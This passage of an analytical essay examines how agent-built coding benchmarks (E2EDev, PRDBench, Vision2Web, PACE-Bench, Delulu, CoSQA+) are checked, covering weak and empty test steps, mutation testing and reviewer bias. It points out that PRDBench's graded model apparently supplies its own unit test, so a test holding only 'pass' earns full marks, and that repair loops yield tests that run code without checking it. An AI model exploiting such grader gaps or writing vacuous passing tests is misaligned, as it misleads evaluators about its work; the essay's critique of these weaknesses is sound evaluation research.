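A surviving mutant does not always mean that a test is weak. If the page starts the sound just before the highlight instead of just after it, no user will notice, and no reasonable test should fail. Such a change produces an equivalent mutant, and no general method can identify all of them. Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016), in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, cite equivalent mutants and the computation needed to run so many tests as the two reasons few developers used mutation testing.

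Their version, which takes less computation, removes all the code inside one function at a time and checks whether any test fails. Niedermayr and colleagues call a function pseudo-tested if tests run it but none fails when its code is removed. In 14 open-source Java projects, an average of 11% of the functions they examined were pseudo-tested where the tests covered small units of code, compared with 35% where the tests ran the whole system, as E2EDev's browser tests do. They studied these projects years before language models could write test suites, so tests that run code without checking it are not unique to agents.

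The same method would be practical for E2EDev, whose websites are small and have about 15 tests each, but it might still miss the silent piano. If one JavaScript function both plays the note and highlights the key, emptying it removes both, and the test fails because the highlight is missing. A builder would need a mutant that removes only the sound.

Code coverage, a more common measure, would miss the problem because it records which lines of the program the tests run, and clicking the key runs the line that plays the sound. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes mutation analysis as the stronger criterion and cites evidence that tests that detect more mutants also tend to detect more real faults.

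Models can now write mutants aimed at the gaps in a particular test. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and Wang (2026) gave five models problems from HumanEval and MBPP, two older benchmarks of short Python problems, along with each problem's solution and tests. They asked the models for a faulty program that would still pass. The models succeeded in 87.7% of attempts on HumanEval and 79.1% on MBPP, and a stronger check confirmed that the programs were wrong. A benchmark builder could request such a program for each E2EDev script, and a piano that makes no sound would be an obvious example. In *Test vs Mutant* (2026), two agents take turns, one writing mutants and the other writing tests to catch them. E2EDev's loop currently has no way to send a script back for checking too little, but it could if it worked like this.

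### What the 100% pass rate measures

Liu and colleagues report that all the executable tests passed when they validated the finished dataset, "demonstrating the high quality and reliability of E2EDev". They also describe the tests as logically correct. But scripts had to pass on the reference website to leave the repair loop, and a person took over any that the agents could not get to pass. This procedure makes a 100% pass rate almost inevitable, and all 703 scripts would reach it even if they consisted entirely of empty steps.

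If the figure comes from a fresh run of all the scripts, 703 passes without a failure suggest that the average chance of a spurious failure is below about 0.4%, at least on the team's computers. This is some reassurance about false rejection caused by unreliable tests, but not about false acceptance.

A pass rate is more informative when nobody has repaired the tests using the same program they are later evaluated on. In *TestSuiteBench*, agents wrote complete test suites for 165 open-source programs from written specifications, without access to the reference program. Egashira and colleagues then ran the tests on the reference program and on an average of 74 mutants per program, each violating one requirement. The existing reference suites detected every mutant, so a perfect score was possible.

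| Model | Tests that passed on the reference program | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same pass rate, but GPT-6 Astra's tests caught a third more mutants. Some of the misses were simple. For example, one specification required a command to accept several files, and the mutant ignored the second. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with one file and Claude Opus 5 with two, so only Claude Opus 5's test caught the fault.

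Egashira and colleagues also found that giving agents the reference program while they wrote the tests did not change their mutation scores. This suggests that running scripts on a correct program, as E2EDev's loop does, won't make them better at catching incorrect ones. The scores don't transfer to E2EDev, because its human reviewers had already approved the scenarios and the agent only had to write the code for them. Agents drafted the specifications and mutants for *TestSuiteBench*, and a final manual inspection led to corrections in 34 of the 165 cases.

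The best evidence on whether E2EDev's scripts give correct verdicts comes from Liu and colleagues' separate analysis of why models fail. For ten of the benchmark's tasks, testers used the websites that 36 combinations of model and framework had built, and judged in a browser whether each website met a requirement. Their agreement with the automatic verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74, compared with 0.86 among the testers.

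If roughly half of the verdicts were passes, a kappa of 0.74 means that people and scripts agreed about 87% of the time, so most of the scripts' verdicts were probably right. Liu and colleagues do not report how many of the disagreements were false acceptances, so readers can't tell from the kappa how common faults like the piano's are.

### The comparison with manual annotation

Liu and colleagues compare the pipeline's results with those of their earlier manual trial, the week in which five annotators finished an average of five projects each:

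| | Manual annotation | Agents with human review |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that could be executed | About 80% | 100% |
| Tests per project | 6.5 | 15 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.23 | About 0.79 |
| Time per project | Much more than 3.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Cost of model use per project | Not reported | $0.48 |

Model use cost 48 cents per project, or about $22 for the whole benchmark, which is negligible compared with the cost of the reviewers' time.

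The manual group worked with a chatbot and had no background in software testing. The pipeline's reviewers included people with testing experience, and they had a written protocol, a senior colleague who checked their work, and agents that ran and repaired the scripts. Any of these differences could explain the pipeline's better results. The difference between 80% and 100% executable tests is especially hard to attribute to the reviewers, because the repair loop guarantees the higher figure.

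The two kappa values may not measure the same thing. The 0.23 comes from only 14 distinct tests, which remained after Liu and colleagues pooled the five annotators' work and removed duplicates. It presumably reflects whether the annotators independently thought of the same tests. The comparison table gives 0.79 as the corresponding agreement on test cases, but the paper explains the calculation only for project selection, where annotators accepted or rejected existing websites. Even if reviewers reached 0.79 on test cases, they were judging existing drafts, and two testers can easily agree that a test is sound when neither would have thought of it.

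The time saved is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues do not specify whether 3.5 hours is one person's work on a project or the time a team of five spent on it, which would amount to 17.5 hours of work. The manual group would have spent about eight hours per project if they worked a 40-hour week, although they produced fewer than half as many tests.

The comparison also lacks a group in which the agents worked alone, so it can't show how much the human reviewers improved the benchmark. The correction rates don't measure how many grading errors the reviewers prevented. To measure that, Liu and colleagues could have sent the uncorrected scenarios through the same repair loop and run both sets of tests on the websites that models built. Where the verdicts differed, a tester could have tried the website and decided which verdict was right.

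### BrinAI and the check on its output

*An Agent-Based Approach for Automating Behavior-Driven Development* (Alcântara Júnior, Costa and Montandon, 2026) presents BrinAI, a newer system that does the same job as E2EDev's Test Automation Engineer. One agent plans the code for a scenario, a second writes it and a third repairs it. All three run on GPT-5 mini, a small, inexpensive model. The test set is 171 scenarios that developers wrote for open-source projects in Java, JavaScript and Ruby. BrinAI runs its code with Cucumber on the real project and has up to four attempts.

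BrinAI produced passing code for 77 scenarios (45.0%), compared with 22 (12.9%) for the best single prompt. It cost about 10 cents per scenario, while the prompt cost half a cent. E2EDev's agents passed without human help in about 80% of cases with an older model, but they had six attempts, worked on small websites with labelled elements, and used scenarios that reviewers had already made more explicit.

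Alcântara Júnior and colleagues acknowledge that passing is not enough, because a generated step can leave out interactions or assertions and still run. They therefore also measured reproduction recall, the share of the function calls in a developer's own step that also appear in the generated one. The mean was 0.392 and the median 0.350. An empty step would score zero if the developer's version contained any calls, so this measure would detect the problem with the piano's sound step if a human-written script existed to compare it with.

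Low recall doesn't prove that a step is wrong, since two programmers can write the same check differently. In one passing scenario, BrinAI's code and the developer's both looked for a link in a server's response, but the step scored 0.5 because BrinAI fetched the response through a different function. For at least a quarter of the JavaScript scenarios, the generated code shared no calls with the developers' code. The cause could be empty steps or just a different choice of library. Alcântara Júnior and colleagues discuss two scenarios in detail, both from Java projects, and leave an evaluation by developers to future work.

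E2EDev cites an earlier study in which people read the generated scripts. Ferreira and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write browser tests from scenarios and evaluated 50 of them by hand. Of these, 60% accurately reflected the scenarios, 8% needed minor fixes, the model had to redo 24% with more information, and 8% were unusable. A repair loop would probably have caught some of the bad scripts, the ones that failed when run. Reading 50 passing E2EDev scripts in the same way would take a few hours and give a first estimate of how many contain steps like the piano's.

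## PRDBench and Vision2Web: whether the agent or the expert writes the first draft

In E2EDev, agents write every first draft and people correct it. This saves work, but reviewers tend to judge what the draft contains and can easily overlook a test that the agent never wrote. Alternatively, an expert can decide what to test before an agent fills in the details.

PRDBench relies on agents for more of the first draft than E2EDev does, since its agents write even the reference program. In Vision2Web, an expert writes the first draft, but only for the hardest tasks. PACE-Bench, a more recent benchmark, starts with agents but has them draft the grading criteria twice from different evidence.

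### PRDBench: agents draft and developers run the tests

*Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRDBench, a set of 50 Python projects with 1,262 grading criteria. The model under test receives a product requirement document (PRD), which describes what a program should do, and builds the program from scratch. An agent then runs the commands listed in the criteria, compares the results with the expected ones and scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2.

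The team builds each project in five steps:

1. A language model or a coding agent turns a task idea, such as a user request or a student thesis, into a PRD. GPT-4.1 then outlines the tests.
2. A coding agent writes a scaffold, a version of the program that fixes its modules and function names. It also expands the outline into criteria, with commands to run and the output to expect.
3. Annotators run the tests. They check that the commands work on the scaffold and that the expected output agrees with the PRD.
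4. If they find a problem, they describe it to the agent, which repairs the scaffold or the criteria. The annotators then check again.
5. Once they find no more problems, the team removes the scaffold, so that the model under test cannot copy it.

The annotators do not have to write code or criteria. A project takes about eight hours on average, and the whole benchmark takes about 400.

The scaffold is the reference solution during construction, but it is a weaker reference than E2EDev's websites, which real developers had written and published. Fu and colleagues accept that a complex algorithm in the scaffold may be incorrect "as long as it does not affect the annotation process", so a test that passes on the scaffold may still expect the wrong answer, even if the format is right.

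In the main experiment, the model under test receives the criteria as well as the PRD. The criteria list every function name and output format that the tests require, which should prevent most false rejections caused by hidden preconditions and underspecified tasks, but they also show how little a weak test checks.

### What a reviewer without domain knowledge can detect

Fu and colleagues conclude that annotators need only undergraduate-level knowledge of software engineering or a related field, but most of their own annotators had more. The seven people who built the projects had worked as developers for between one and ten years, 5.4 on average. Four of them had degrees in other subjects, including health service management and economics. This staffing supports only the narrower claim that working developers can carry out the procedure without specialist knowledge of each project's field.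 It does not show whether they catch the errors a specialist would.

The paper's example project recommends a site for a logistics centre to supply McDonald's restaurants in the Chinese province of Anhui. One step calculates the centroid, or average position, of the restaurants. The step's criterion requires a longitude between 115 and 120 and a latitude between 30 and 35.

This check catches some mistakes, such as swapping longitude and latitude. But the permitted rectangle measures about 470 by 555 kilometres, so a function that always returns longitude 117 and latitude 32, without reading the restaurants' coordinates, passes. Almost any wrong average also passes, because if all the restaurants lie inside the rectangle, every average of their positions does too, however it is weighted.

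Logistics planners usually give more weight to places that need more deliveries. Suppose one restaurant, at longitude 117 and latitude 32, receives nine deliveries a week, and another, at longitude 119 and latitude 34, receives one. The weighted centroid is at longitude 117.2 and latitude 32.2. A program that ignores the deliveries returns 118 and 33, more than 100 kilometres away, and still passes this criterion. The criterion does not test the calculation itself, though another of the project's criteria may.

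A reviewer can find the fixed-point program without knowing logistics, by asking which wrong programs would pass the test. PRDBench's procedure does not include that question. Its annotators confirm that the test runs and that its expected result fits the PRD, and a centroid somewhere near Anhui fits. The missing weights are harder to notice because the annotator has to know, or look up, how planners use the method. Either kind of reviewer could then repair the test by calculating the centroid of three restaurants by hand and requiring that answer.

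A sample criterion in the judging agent's instructions depends more on domain knowledge. It concerns an epidemic simulation and the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one case infects in a population without immunity. The program should divide the infection rate, 0.05, by the recovery rate, 0.1, and display 0.5. Any annotator can check this division, but the expected output field requires only that with default parameters "R0 should show a reasonable value", and the judge must follow this field if it conflicts with the criterion's description. An annotator with no background in epidemiology cannot tell which values are reasonable. An epidemiologist might question even the 0.5, because an outbreak with an R0 below 1 dies out.

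An error in the PRD would be even harder to catch, because agents write the PRD and the annotators use it as their standard. If an agent inverted the formula in the PRD and copied the error into the criterion, the program would divide the recovery rate by the infection rate and display 2. The annotator would find that the program, the criterion and the PRD all agreed, and 2 would look at least as plausible as 0.5. E2EDev's reviewers, by contrast, could compare each requirement with a website that existed before the agents started.

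Catching other faults takes only an attentive developer. A sample report covers a program that builds Huffman codes, which compress text. One of its criteria runs a unit test from the folder where the model under test puts its own code, so the model apparently supplies the test that grades it. A test with the right name and only `pass` inside would pass. The judge is told to rely on the test result without checking the code's logic, so the model would receive full marks. The model being graded could therefore introduce the same fault that an agent introduced into E2EDev's piano script during construction.

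### Five rounds of repair

To make the benchmark difficult, Fu and colleagues kept only projects that had gone through at least five rounds of refinement. A round takes place when an annotator reports a problem, so in a project with five rounds, the drafting agent repeatedly made mistakes or failed to repair them. If one agent struggles to write a program and its tests, other agents may well struggle to write that program too. The rule would also exclude any project whose first draft was sound, because it would need no repairs.

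The number of rounds depends on the errors annotators noticed, so it does not show how many they missed. For example, a project might start with 20 faults. A developer can see ten of them, with a 50% chance of noticing each one in any round, but the other ten require knowledge of the project's field. After five rounds of successful repairs, the expected number of visible faults left is 10 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.3, while all ten of the others remain. The annotators would reasonably believe they had finished, and a reader might take the five rounds as a sign of quality.

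The rule might even favour projects with more errors left, if projects with many visible faults also tend to have many invisible ones. But it would also drop projects with only invisible faults, because they would seem finished after one round. Telling which effect is larger would require a count of the remaining errors, and Fu and colleagues report neither that count nor the number of corrections that annotators requested. If specialists checked the finished criteria for even ten of the projects, their results would give a first estimate of the benchmark's residual error rate, the share of items still wrong after review.

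In the first version of the paper, the team compared the automatic verdicts with human ones. Two annotators, both final-year undergraduates, scored 282 test cases from 16 submitted programs. Their scores matched those of the judging agent, which the team has since replaced, in 81.6% of cases. In another 15.2%, one side gave full marks and the other gave none. The comparison tests whether the agent applies the criteria as people do. If a program returned a fixed point near Anhui, the annotators and the agent would agree in giving it full marks for the centroid.

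### Vision2Web: experts decide what to test

*Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, March 2026) presents a benchmark of 193 web development tasks based on real websites. The model under test receives pictures of the pages and has to build a site that looks and works like them.

The human contribution varies with task difficulty. For 100 static pages, a model compares the finished page with the picture, so the tests need little drafting. For 66 websites that mainly involve moving between pages, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, infers the navigation from the pictures and writes most of the tests. Experts write the first draft only for the remaining 27 tasks, which are full websites with accounts and databases. These tasks have about 28 test cases each, or roughly 760 of the benchmark's 1,255.

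For each of these websites, PhD researchers read the requirement document and draft test workflows, which are sequences of actions and checks that share one browser session. They decide what to test, in what order, and which steps depend on earlier ones. Claude Code then turns each step into specific clicks, inputs and expected results, and suggests boundary cases. People do the final quality control. Vision2Web justifies this order on the grounds that agents working alone may omit critical edge cases and dependencies between features.

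One of their workflows tests a discussion forum for Airbnb hosts. The tester logs in with the phone number 12345678 and opens the page for writing a post. The tester enters a title, chooses a topic and presses "Submit" without writing any text. The site should reject the post and show an error message. The tester then adds text and submits again. This time the site should publish the post under the original title.

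Much of this test's value comes from the expert's plan. A site could handle each step correctly in isolation and still fail as a whole, for example by reporting the missing text but publishing the empty post anyway. An agent that drafted one scenario per feature might test only a successful post.

Even so, the finished workflow seems to rely on two unstated assumptions. The shortened requirement document that He and colleagues print calls for phone login "with validation" but gives no format. A site that accepts only ten-digit numbers would meet this requirement but reject 12345678, which would make all the later steps fail. The last step also works only if the form still contains the title after the failed submission. If a site clears the form, it would refuse the second submission, and the tester would record a failure. The full requirement document may settle both points, but if it does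 not, correct websites like these would fail the test.

Claude Code was responsible for execution details like these, although the paper does not identify who wrote each line. An expert planning a test for a rejected post is thinking about posts, and the phone number is only a way to reach the right page. Someone has to check such details after the agent adds them, ideally by running the workflow on several differently built sites.

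For these checks, Vision2Web uses an agent instead of a test script, which avoids the empty steps that can spoil a script. The agent operates the website through its screen and decides whether each expected result appears. This makes the benchmark more tolerant of different designs, but the agent makes errors of its own. People examined 250 of its verdicts and found 218 (87.2%) correct. At that rate, a full website with 28 checks would receive three or four wrong verdicts. For visual similarity, the automatic judge's rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 with human rankings, compared with 0.78 between people's rankings.

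None of these figures measures the quality of the tests. Vision2Web does not report how many steps the experts changed in the final quality control, how many boundary cases they accepted from Claude Code, or whether two experts would have planned similar workflows. Its reason for having experts go first is plausible, but it gives no count of what agents omitted when they worked alone.

### PACE-Bench: two automatic drafts and a final audit

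PACE-Bench, which Liu, Guan and colleagues introduced in *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (October 2026), also has agents draft the criteria, but from two independent sources. Its 43 tasks come from production work at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where developers had asked a coding agent to change existing software and had accepted the result. It grades programs against 750 "Code Points", acceptance conditions with fixed weights. A language model assesses most of them by reading the submitted code. PACE-Bench runs no tests, so it is not an executable benchmark, but its builders also had to find out what a correct program must do.

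One automatic pass reads only the PRD and lists the behaviour it requires. Another reads only the accepted code and lists what changed. A third step compares the lists, removes incidental changes and sends experts any requirements that appear only in the PRD. This prevents a common kind of over-strict test, because a name that appears only in generated code can't become mandatory.

In the last step, employees who know the relevant part of the business chose 43 of 75 candidate tasks, then checked whether the PRD supported each Code Point and whether any important condition was missing. They revised or removed 56 Code Points, or about 7% if the count covers only the chosen tasks. This is far below E2EDev's correction rates, but automatic steps had already refined the Code Points and discarded the tasks on which the two lists disagreed most. Liu, Guan and colleagues do not separate changes in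 wording from changes in substance, or say how many conditions the experts added.

The best evidence for drafting from two sources comes from the code that Alibaba's developers had accepted, which fully met 736 of the 750 Code Points. Experts examined the other 14 and confirmed that the PRD explicitly required something the accepted code left out. E2EDev could not have produced this result, because it excludes any test that fails on the reference website. PACE-Bench kept the 14 conditions, which shows that its criteria do more than describe an existing program. The experts did not review the 736 passing verdicts, so the judge may have missed other gaps in the accepted code.

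The team also graded programs that should fail. Unchanged code and code with unrelated changes both scored 0 out of 100, and code with the expected names but empty functions scored 4. These controls would have exposed a grader like τ-bench's, which rewarded an empty reply, but would not reveal a Code Point that accepts a plausible program with one wrong calculation.

Domain experts may also overlook information missing from the PRD because they already know it. Some Code Points follow directly from the PRD's wording, while others require the model to infer what the business wants. Eight models averaged 75.0 out of 100 on the 13 tasks where fewer than a quarter of the points required inference, and 56.8 on the 14 tasks where more than half did. Liu, Guan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that inferring requirements is difficult, but underspecified tasks would produce the same pattern.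 An employee who has worked on a shopping platform for years may find a condition obvious, and therefore approve it, even though nobody could derive it from the document. A reviewer from outside the company would be a better judge of whether the PRD contains enough information.

The paper's most impressive figure, 95.2% agreement between the automatic verdicts and a consensus of three technical annotators, again concerns verdicts on submitted programs. The annotators saw a verdict for each Code Point, with the evidence cited for it, and assessed whether it was justified instead of grading the programs from scratch. If these were the pipeline's own verdicts, as seems likely, some of the agreement may come from annotators accepting a label because it was already there, a problem that builders of other benchmarks have also had to deal with.

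### Which errors each order tends to prevent

The three benchmarks differ in who drafts, who reviews and what their builders counted:

| | PRDBench | Vision2Web (full websites) | PACE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft of the criteria | Agents | PhD researchers | Agents, from two sources |
| Human review | Developers run the tests and request repairs | Final quality control | Business experts choose tasks and audit criteria |
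| Reported corrections by people | No count | No count | 56 Code Points revised or removed |
| Automatic verdicts that matched human ones | 81.6% (earlier judge) | 87.2% (all interactive tasks) | 95.2% |

When agents draft first, reviewers can readily catch errors visible in the draft or in a run, such as commands that don't work, function names that don't match, expected results that contradict the PRD, and hallucinated test cases. Agents also supply many concrete checks at little cost, about 25 per project in PRDBench. The errors most likely to survive are missing tests, weak tests such as the centroid check, and mistakes the agent has copied from one document into the next. More rounds of the same review would do little to catch these.

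Experts who write the first draft are more likely to prevent low-coverage tests, because they decide what matters before an agent has narrowed the choice. If they work from a requirement document, as in Vision2Web, they also avoid turning a bug in an existing program into a requirement. A final review is still needed, because the details the agent adds can contain hidden preconditions, as the forum workflow suggests, or empty steps like the one in E2EDev's piano script.

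The choice of reviewer matters too, separately from whether the agent or the expert drafts first. PRDBench would probably gain more from a logistics specialist spending an hour on the centroid project than from another developer rerunning its tests. Most users know enough to judge the behaviour of a forum or a menu, so testing skill matters more there than knowledge of the field.

This comparison rests mostly on reasoning and single examples. None of the three papers compares agent-first and expert-first drafting on the same tasks, and the benchmarks differ too much in their programs, reviewers and graders for their figures to show which order works better. A direct test would give two groups of equally qualified experts the same requirement documents and the same number of hours. One group would correct an agent's draft, and the other would write a plan for an agent to complete. The researchers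 would then run both sets of tests on the same correct and faulty programs and count the false rejections and false acceptances.

A third group could have the expert and the agent draft separately and then merge their lists. The overlap would give a rough estimate of how many scenarios both had missed. Suppose the expert lists 20 valid scenarios and the agent lists 30, with 15 in common. The expert has found half of the agent's scenarios, so if the drafts are independent, the expert's 20 are probably about half of all the scenarios worth testing. That would make 40 in total, and the merged list of 35 would be missing five. The true number missing would probably be higher, because experts and agents are likely to overlook some of the same obscure cases. Neither agent-first nor expert-first drafting allows this estimate, since whoever works second has already read the first draft.

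## Delulu and CoSQA+: labels settled by running code

E2EDev's reviewers changed nearly half of the drafted test cases. In Delulu, a code completion benchmark, reviewers edited about one item in nine and rejected only six of 1,957. Before review, Delulu's builders ran a correct and an incorrect version of each program and kept the item only if the correct version worked and the incorrect one failed. This check may have left reviewers little to correct, but they also saw which version was labelled correct and may have just accepted the label.

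### How Delulu proves that a completion is wrong

Delulu (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) tests fill-in-the-middle completion, in which a model is given the code before and after a gap and writes the missing piece, as an editor's autocomplete does. It pairs each correct completion, taken from a public GitHub project, with a hallucinated one that reads naturally but relies on something that does not exist. In one pair, the correct line is `from PIL import Image, ImageFilter` and the hallucinated line is `from Pillow import Image, ImageFilter`. Programmers install the package as Pillow, but Python code has to import it as PIL, so the hallucinated line stops the program.

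The benchmark covers four kinds of invention, each with its own error. In Python, a non-existent module raises an ImportError, a non-existent method an AttributeError, an argument that the function doesn't accept a TypeError, and an undefined variable a NameError. The builders produce and check the pairs in four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet rewrites a real completion, changing one element and giving no hint that the result is wrong.
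2. Four models judge the two completions separately. A pair scores one point for each model that accepts the hallucinated version and half a point for each that rejects the correct one. Pairs with less than one point are too easy, and the builders drop them. They also search for more code like the cases that the models misjudged, and repeat the process.
3. An automatic check discards source files that depend on other files in the same project. Only about 5% of the files remain.
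4. Both versions of the complete file run in a container, an isolated environment with the necessary libraries. The correct version must run without errors, and the hallucinated one must raise the expected error.

About 40% of the remaining pairs passed the last step on the first attempt. For the others, Claude Sonnet read the error message and repaired the container, for example by installing a missing library. Up to three such repairs raised the share that passed to about 75%.

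This loop is safer than E2EDev's, in which an agent rewrites the test itself until it passes. Here Claude Sonnet changes only the environment, and the hallucinated version must still fail, so it in effect serves as a mutant. If a check were as empty as the sound step in E2EDev's piano script, both versions would pass and the builders would discard the pair.

### Six rejections among 1,957 pairs

Three experts with professional programming experience then reviewed the 1,957 pairs that had passed. They accepted 1,744 (89.1%) unchanged, edited 207 (10.6%) and rejected 6 (0.3%). They rejected pairs either because the completion meant to be correct was faulty or because an obvious clue, such as a leftover comment, gave away the hallucinated one.

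The edits changed only the hallucinated completion, either to make it more plausible or to fix a minor fault, so they didn't change which completion was correct. But an edit can invalidate the earlier run. For example, if a reviewer replaced `remove_nulls()`, an invented method for the data library pandas, with the more natural `notnull()`, the "hallucinated" code would work, because pandas has a method with that name. The builders ran all 207 edited pairs again, and every one still raised the expected error.

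There is a good case that execution had already settled the labels. Running an import in a container shows whether Python can import a module called Pillow, which a reader would have to remember. Erfanian and colleagues also asked eight models to judge the finished pairs. The best, Claude 4.5 Opus, judged both completions correctly in 98.1% of the pairs with undefined variables but only 83.4% of those with invented imports. Human reviewers relying on memory might well have introduced errors into the import labels.

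The review may be unreliable because the interface labelled both completions and reviewers were asked to validate those labels. Erfanian and colleagues report no blind stage, planted errors or measure of agreement, and they don't explain how three experts' opinions became one decision per pair.

One of the paper's examples suggests that the checks missed an error. It illustrates an invented method by replacing `route` with `endpoint`, but the resulting error is that `endpoint()` received an unexpected argument. A method called `endpoint` must therefore exist, and the error belongs to the category of unaccepted arguments. The completion is still wrong, but under the benchmark's rules this pair should have failed the container check or gone into another category.

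Planted errors would have shown how many flawed pairs Delulu's reviewers missed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image benchmarks, tested one annotator on 30 images with known labels. The annotator rejected none of the correct labels but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. If Delulu's reviewers had missed the same share of flawed pairs, their six rejections would imply about eight flawed pairs in total, with two or three left in the benchmark. Even if they had missed 90%, 54 of 60 flawed pairs would remain, making up less than 3% of the benchmark. The low rejection rate is therefore reassuring unless the reviewers missed nearly all the flawed pairs.

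Seeing the labels probably did more harm to the reviewers' other task, judging whether each hallucination was plausible. No program can settle that, and a reviewer who already knows that `Pillow` is wrong can't easily tell whether it would have been convincing. The interface could have shown the two completions in random order and asked which one fails before revealing the answer. Pairs that every reviewer solved immediately could then have been considered for editing.

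### How strongly suggested labels influence people

The largest effect comes from a task with no single right answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025) recruited 410 crowdworkers to label quotes from community conversations, mainly about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each quote. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a language model, either as text or already highlighted in the interface.

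Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87%. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. The workers were more confident with suggestions, but no faster.

Suggestions can also make a model look better than it is. When Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 against labels from people who hadn't seen its suggestions, its average F1 score, which penalises both missed and superfluous labels, was 0.47. Against labels from people who had seen them, it was 0.79. The task was subjective, so the experiment can't show which labels were better. It does show that reviewers can agree more because they all saw the same draft, which is a reason to be careful with the kappa values that benchmark builders report.

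In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 participants checked figures, supposedly extracted by AI, against tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some, so they knew the correct answers. Participants caught 82% of slips such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could not spot without understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

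Participants also made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right value, and those with a favourable view of AI overlooked more errors. Delulu's interface creates a similar incentive, because accepting a pair takes less work than editing it. However, the experiment showed suggestions to everyone, so it measures how many errors people miss during review but not how many they would have made on their own.

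The evidence closest to benchmark review comes from *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), in which 29 programmers, nearly all working professionals, reviewed small Java and Python programs with planted faults. The researchers asked each programmer to review one program from scratch and another starting from a review by ChatGPT, though not everyone completed both. Programmers given ChatGPT's review kept an average of 7.1 of its 8.8 comments and concentrated mostly on the lines it mentioned. The median share of planted faults found was 50% with or without ChatGPT's review, and its reviews already listed 42% on average, so the programmers added little to what ChatGPT had found. The result is tentative because there were only 24 reviews of each kind and the model, GPT-4, is old, but it suggests that professional experience doesn't remove the effect.

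*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* recommends consulting the automated review only after finishing a manual one. Some dataset builders already work this way. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels what a text reveals about its speaker, annotators see the model's answer only after giving their own. To check the automatic grader in *RITE* (2026), a benchmark for e-commerce agents, three people independently judged each of 100 agent runs, and the interface locked their answers before revealing the grader's verdict and reasons.

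The majority of participants' blind answers matched the grader's verdict on whether the agent had solved the task in 76% of runs. After participants saw the verdict, 84% of individual responses endorsed it. The first percentage counts runs and the second counts responses, and some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons, but *RITE* treats only the blind answers as its main evidence.

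### CoSQA+: running tests compared with reading code

*CoSQA+* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier example of replacing human labels with execution. It tests code search, in which a developer types a query such as "python os check if folder exists and create otherwise" and a search engine returns suitable functions. Grading the engine requires knowing which functions satisfy which queries. Agents labeled 412,080 pairs of queries and functions for about $257 in total.

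The agents run on DeepSeek-V3. One reads each pair and decides whether it is a clear match, a clear mismatch or uncertain. About a third of the pairs are uncertain, and for these another agent writes a test program, which runs in a container. If the run fails, for instance because a library is missing, an agent tries to repair it. A final agent reads the function, the test and the result, and decides the label.

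Gong and colleagues compared several methods on 1,000 pairs:

| Method | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Agents that write, run and repair tests | 93.9% |
| People who read the code without running tests | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone, without tests | 88.3% |
| Agents that write and run tests but don't repair them | 85.4% |
| Agents that write tests but don't run them | 85.2% |

Without repair, testing produced less accurate labels than DeepSeek-V3 did by reading alone, presumably because a test that crashes over a missing library can't show whether the function is correct. Repair increased the number of correctly labeled pairs by a net 85. The agents also did better than DeepSeek-V3 alone in PHP, Java and Go, although their accuracy there was only 80 to 85%.

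The 93.9% depends on how Gong and colleagues decided which labels were correct. Three Python developers independently wrote test programs for the 1,000 pairs, ran them and labelled the pairs from the results. They settled disagreements by majority vote and discussion. Their initial agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa), was 0.82, compared with 0.60 among people who hadn't used tests.

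This is a careful way to set the labels, but the agents use the same method, so the figure shows how closely agents with tests reproduce the judgements of people with tests. The people who scored 89.1% lacked evidence that both the agents and the developers had. The comparison therefore supports running code over reading it, but doesn't show that agents judge better than people. The agents' practical advantage is speed. They took less than a minute per pair, while an expert needed an average of 34 minutes to write and run tests.

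The developers' labels also contained mistakes. Gong and colleagues examined a small sample of the agents' apparent errors and attributed 30% to human misjudgement, such as when a matching keyword misled the annotators. Another 30% came from ambiguous queries. In 20%, the agents had misunderstood the intent, and in the last 20%, the test had checked what the function did instead of what the query required.

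### When a run can replace a reviewer

The query about creating a folder shows a limit of labelling by execution. One candidate function, `make_folder`, takes a path, creates a folder for each part except the last, and returns the path. The agent's test called it with `test_folder/sub_folder`, and `sub_folder` did not exist afterwards, so the final agent labelled the function a mismatch.

However, the function's parameter is called `file_path`, and the function works well for a path like `reports/data.csv`, creating the folder `reports` and leaving the file for later. That would satisfy a developer who wanted somewhere to save a file. The run showed what the function does with one input, but the label depended on which input the searcher had in mind. Another query, "python fabric verbose logging", could concern logging in general or a library called Fabric. Gong and colleagues had their agents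 test one plausible reading of each query, and a successful run can't show that the searcher meant that reading.

Delulu avoids this problem by choosing questions that can be answered by running code. Erfanian and colleagues left out logic errors, off-by-one errors and outdated functions because labelling them would require project-specific tests or human judgement. The low number of corrections is therefore partly due to what the benchmark covers, and a builder whose tasks concern user intentions can't expect so few.

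Delulu's labels for the two stored completions in each sample are reliable, but the same check can wrongly accept a new completion written by a model. A completion passes if the file compiles and runs without errors. In one sample, the correct code defines a database column that holds text, `column('service', sa.String)`. If a model wrote `sa.Integer` instead, the column would hold whole numbers, but the completion would still pass as long as nothing else in the file raised an error.

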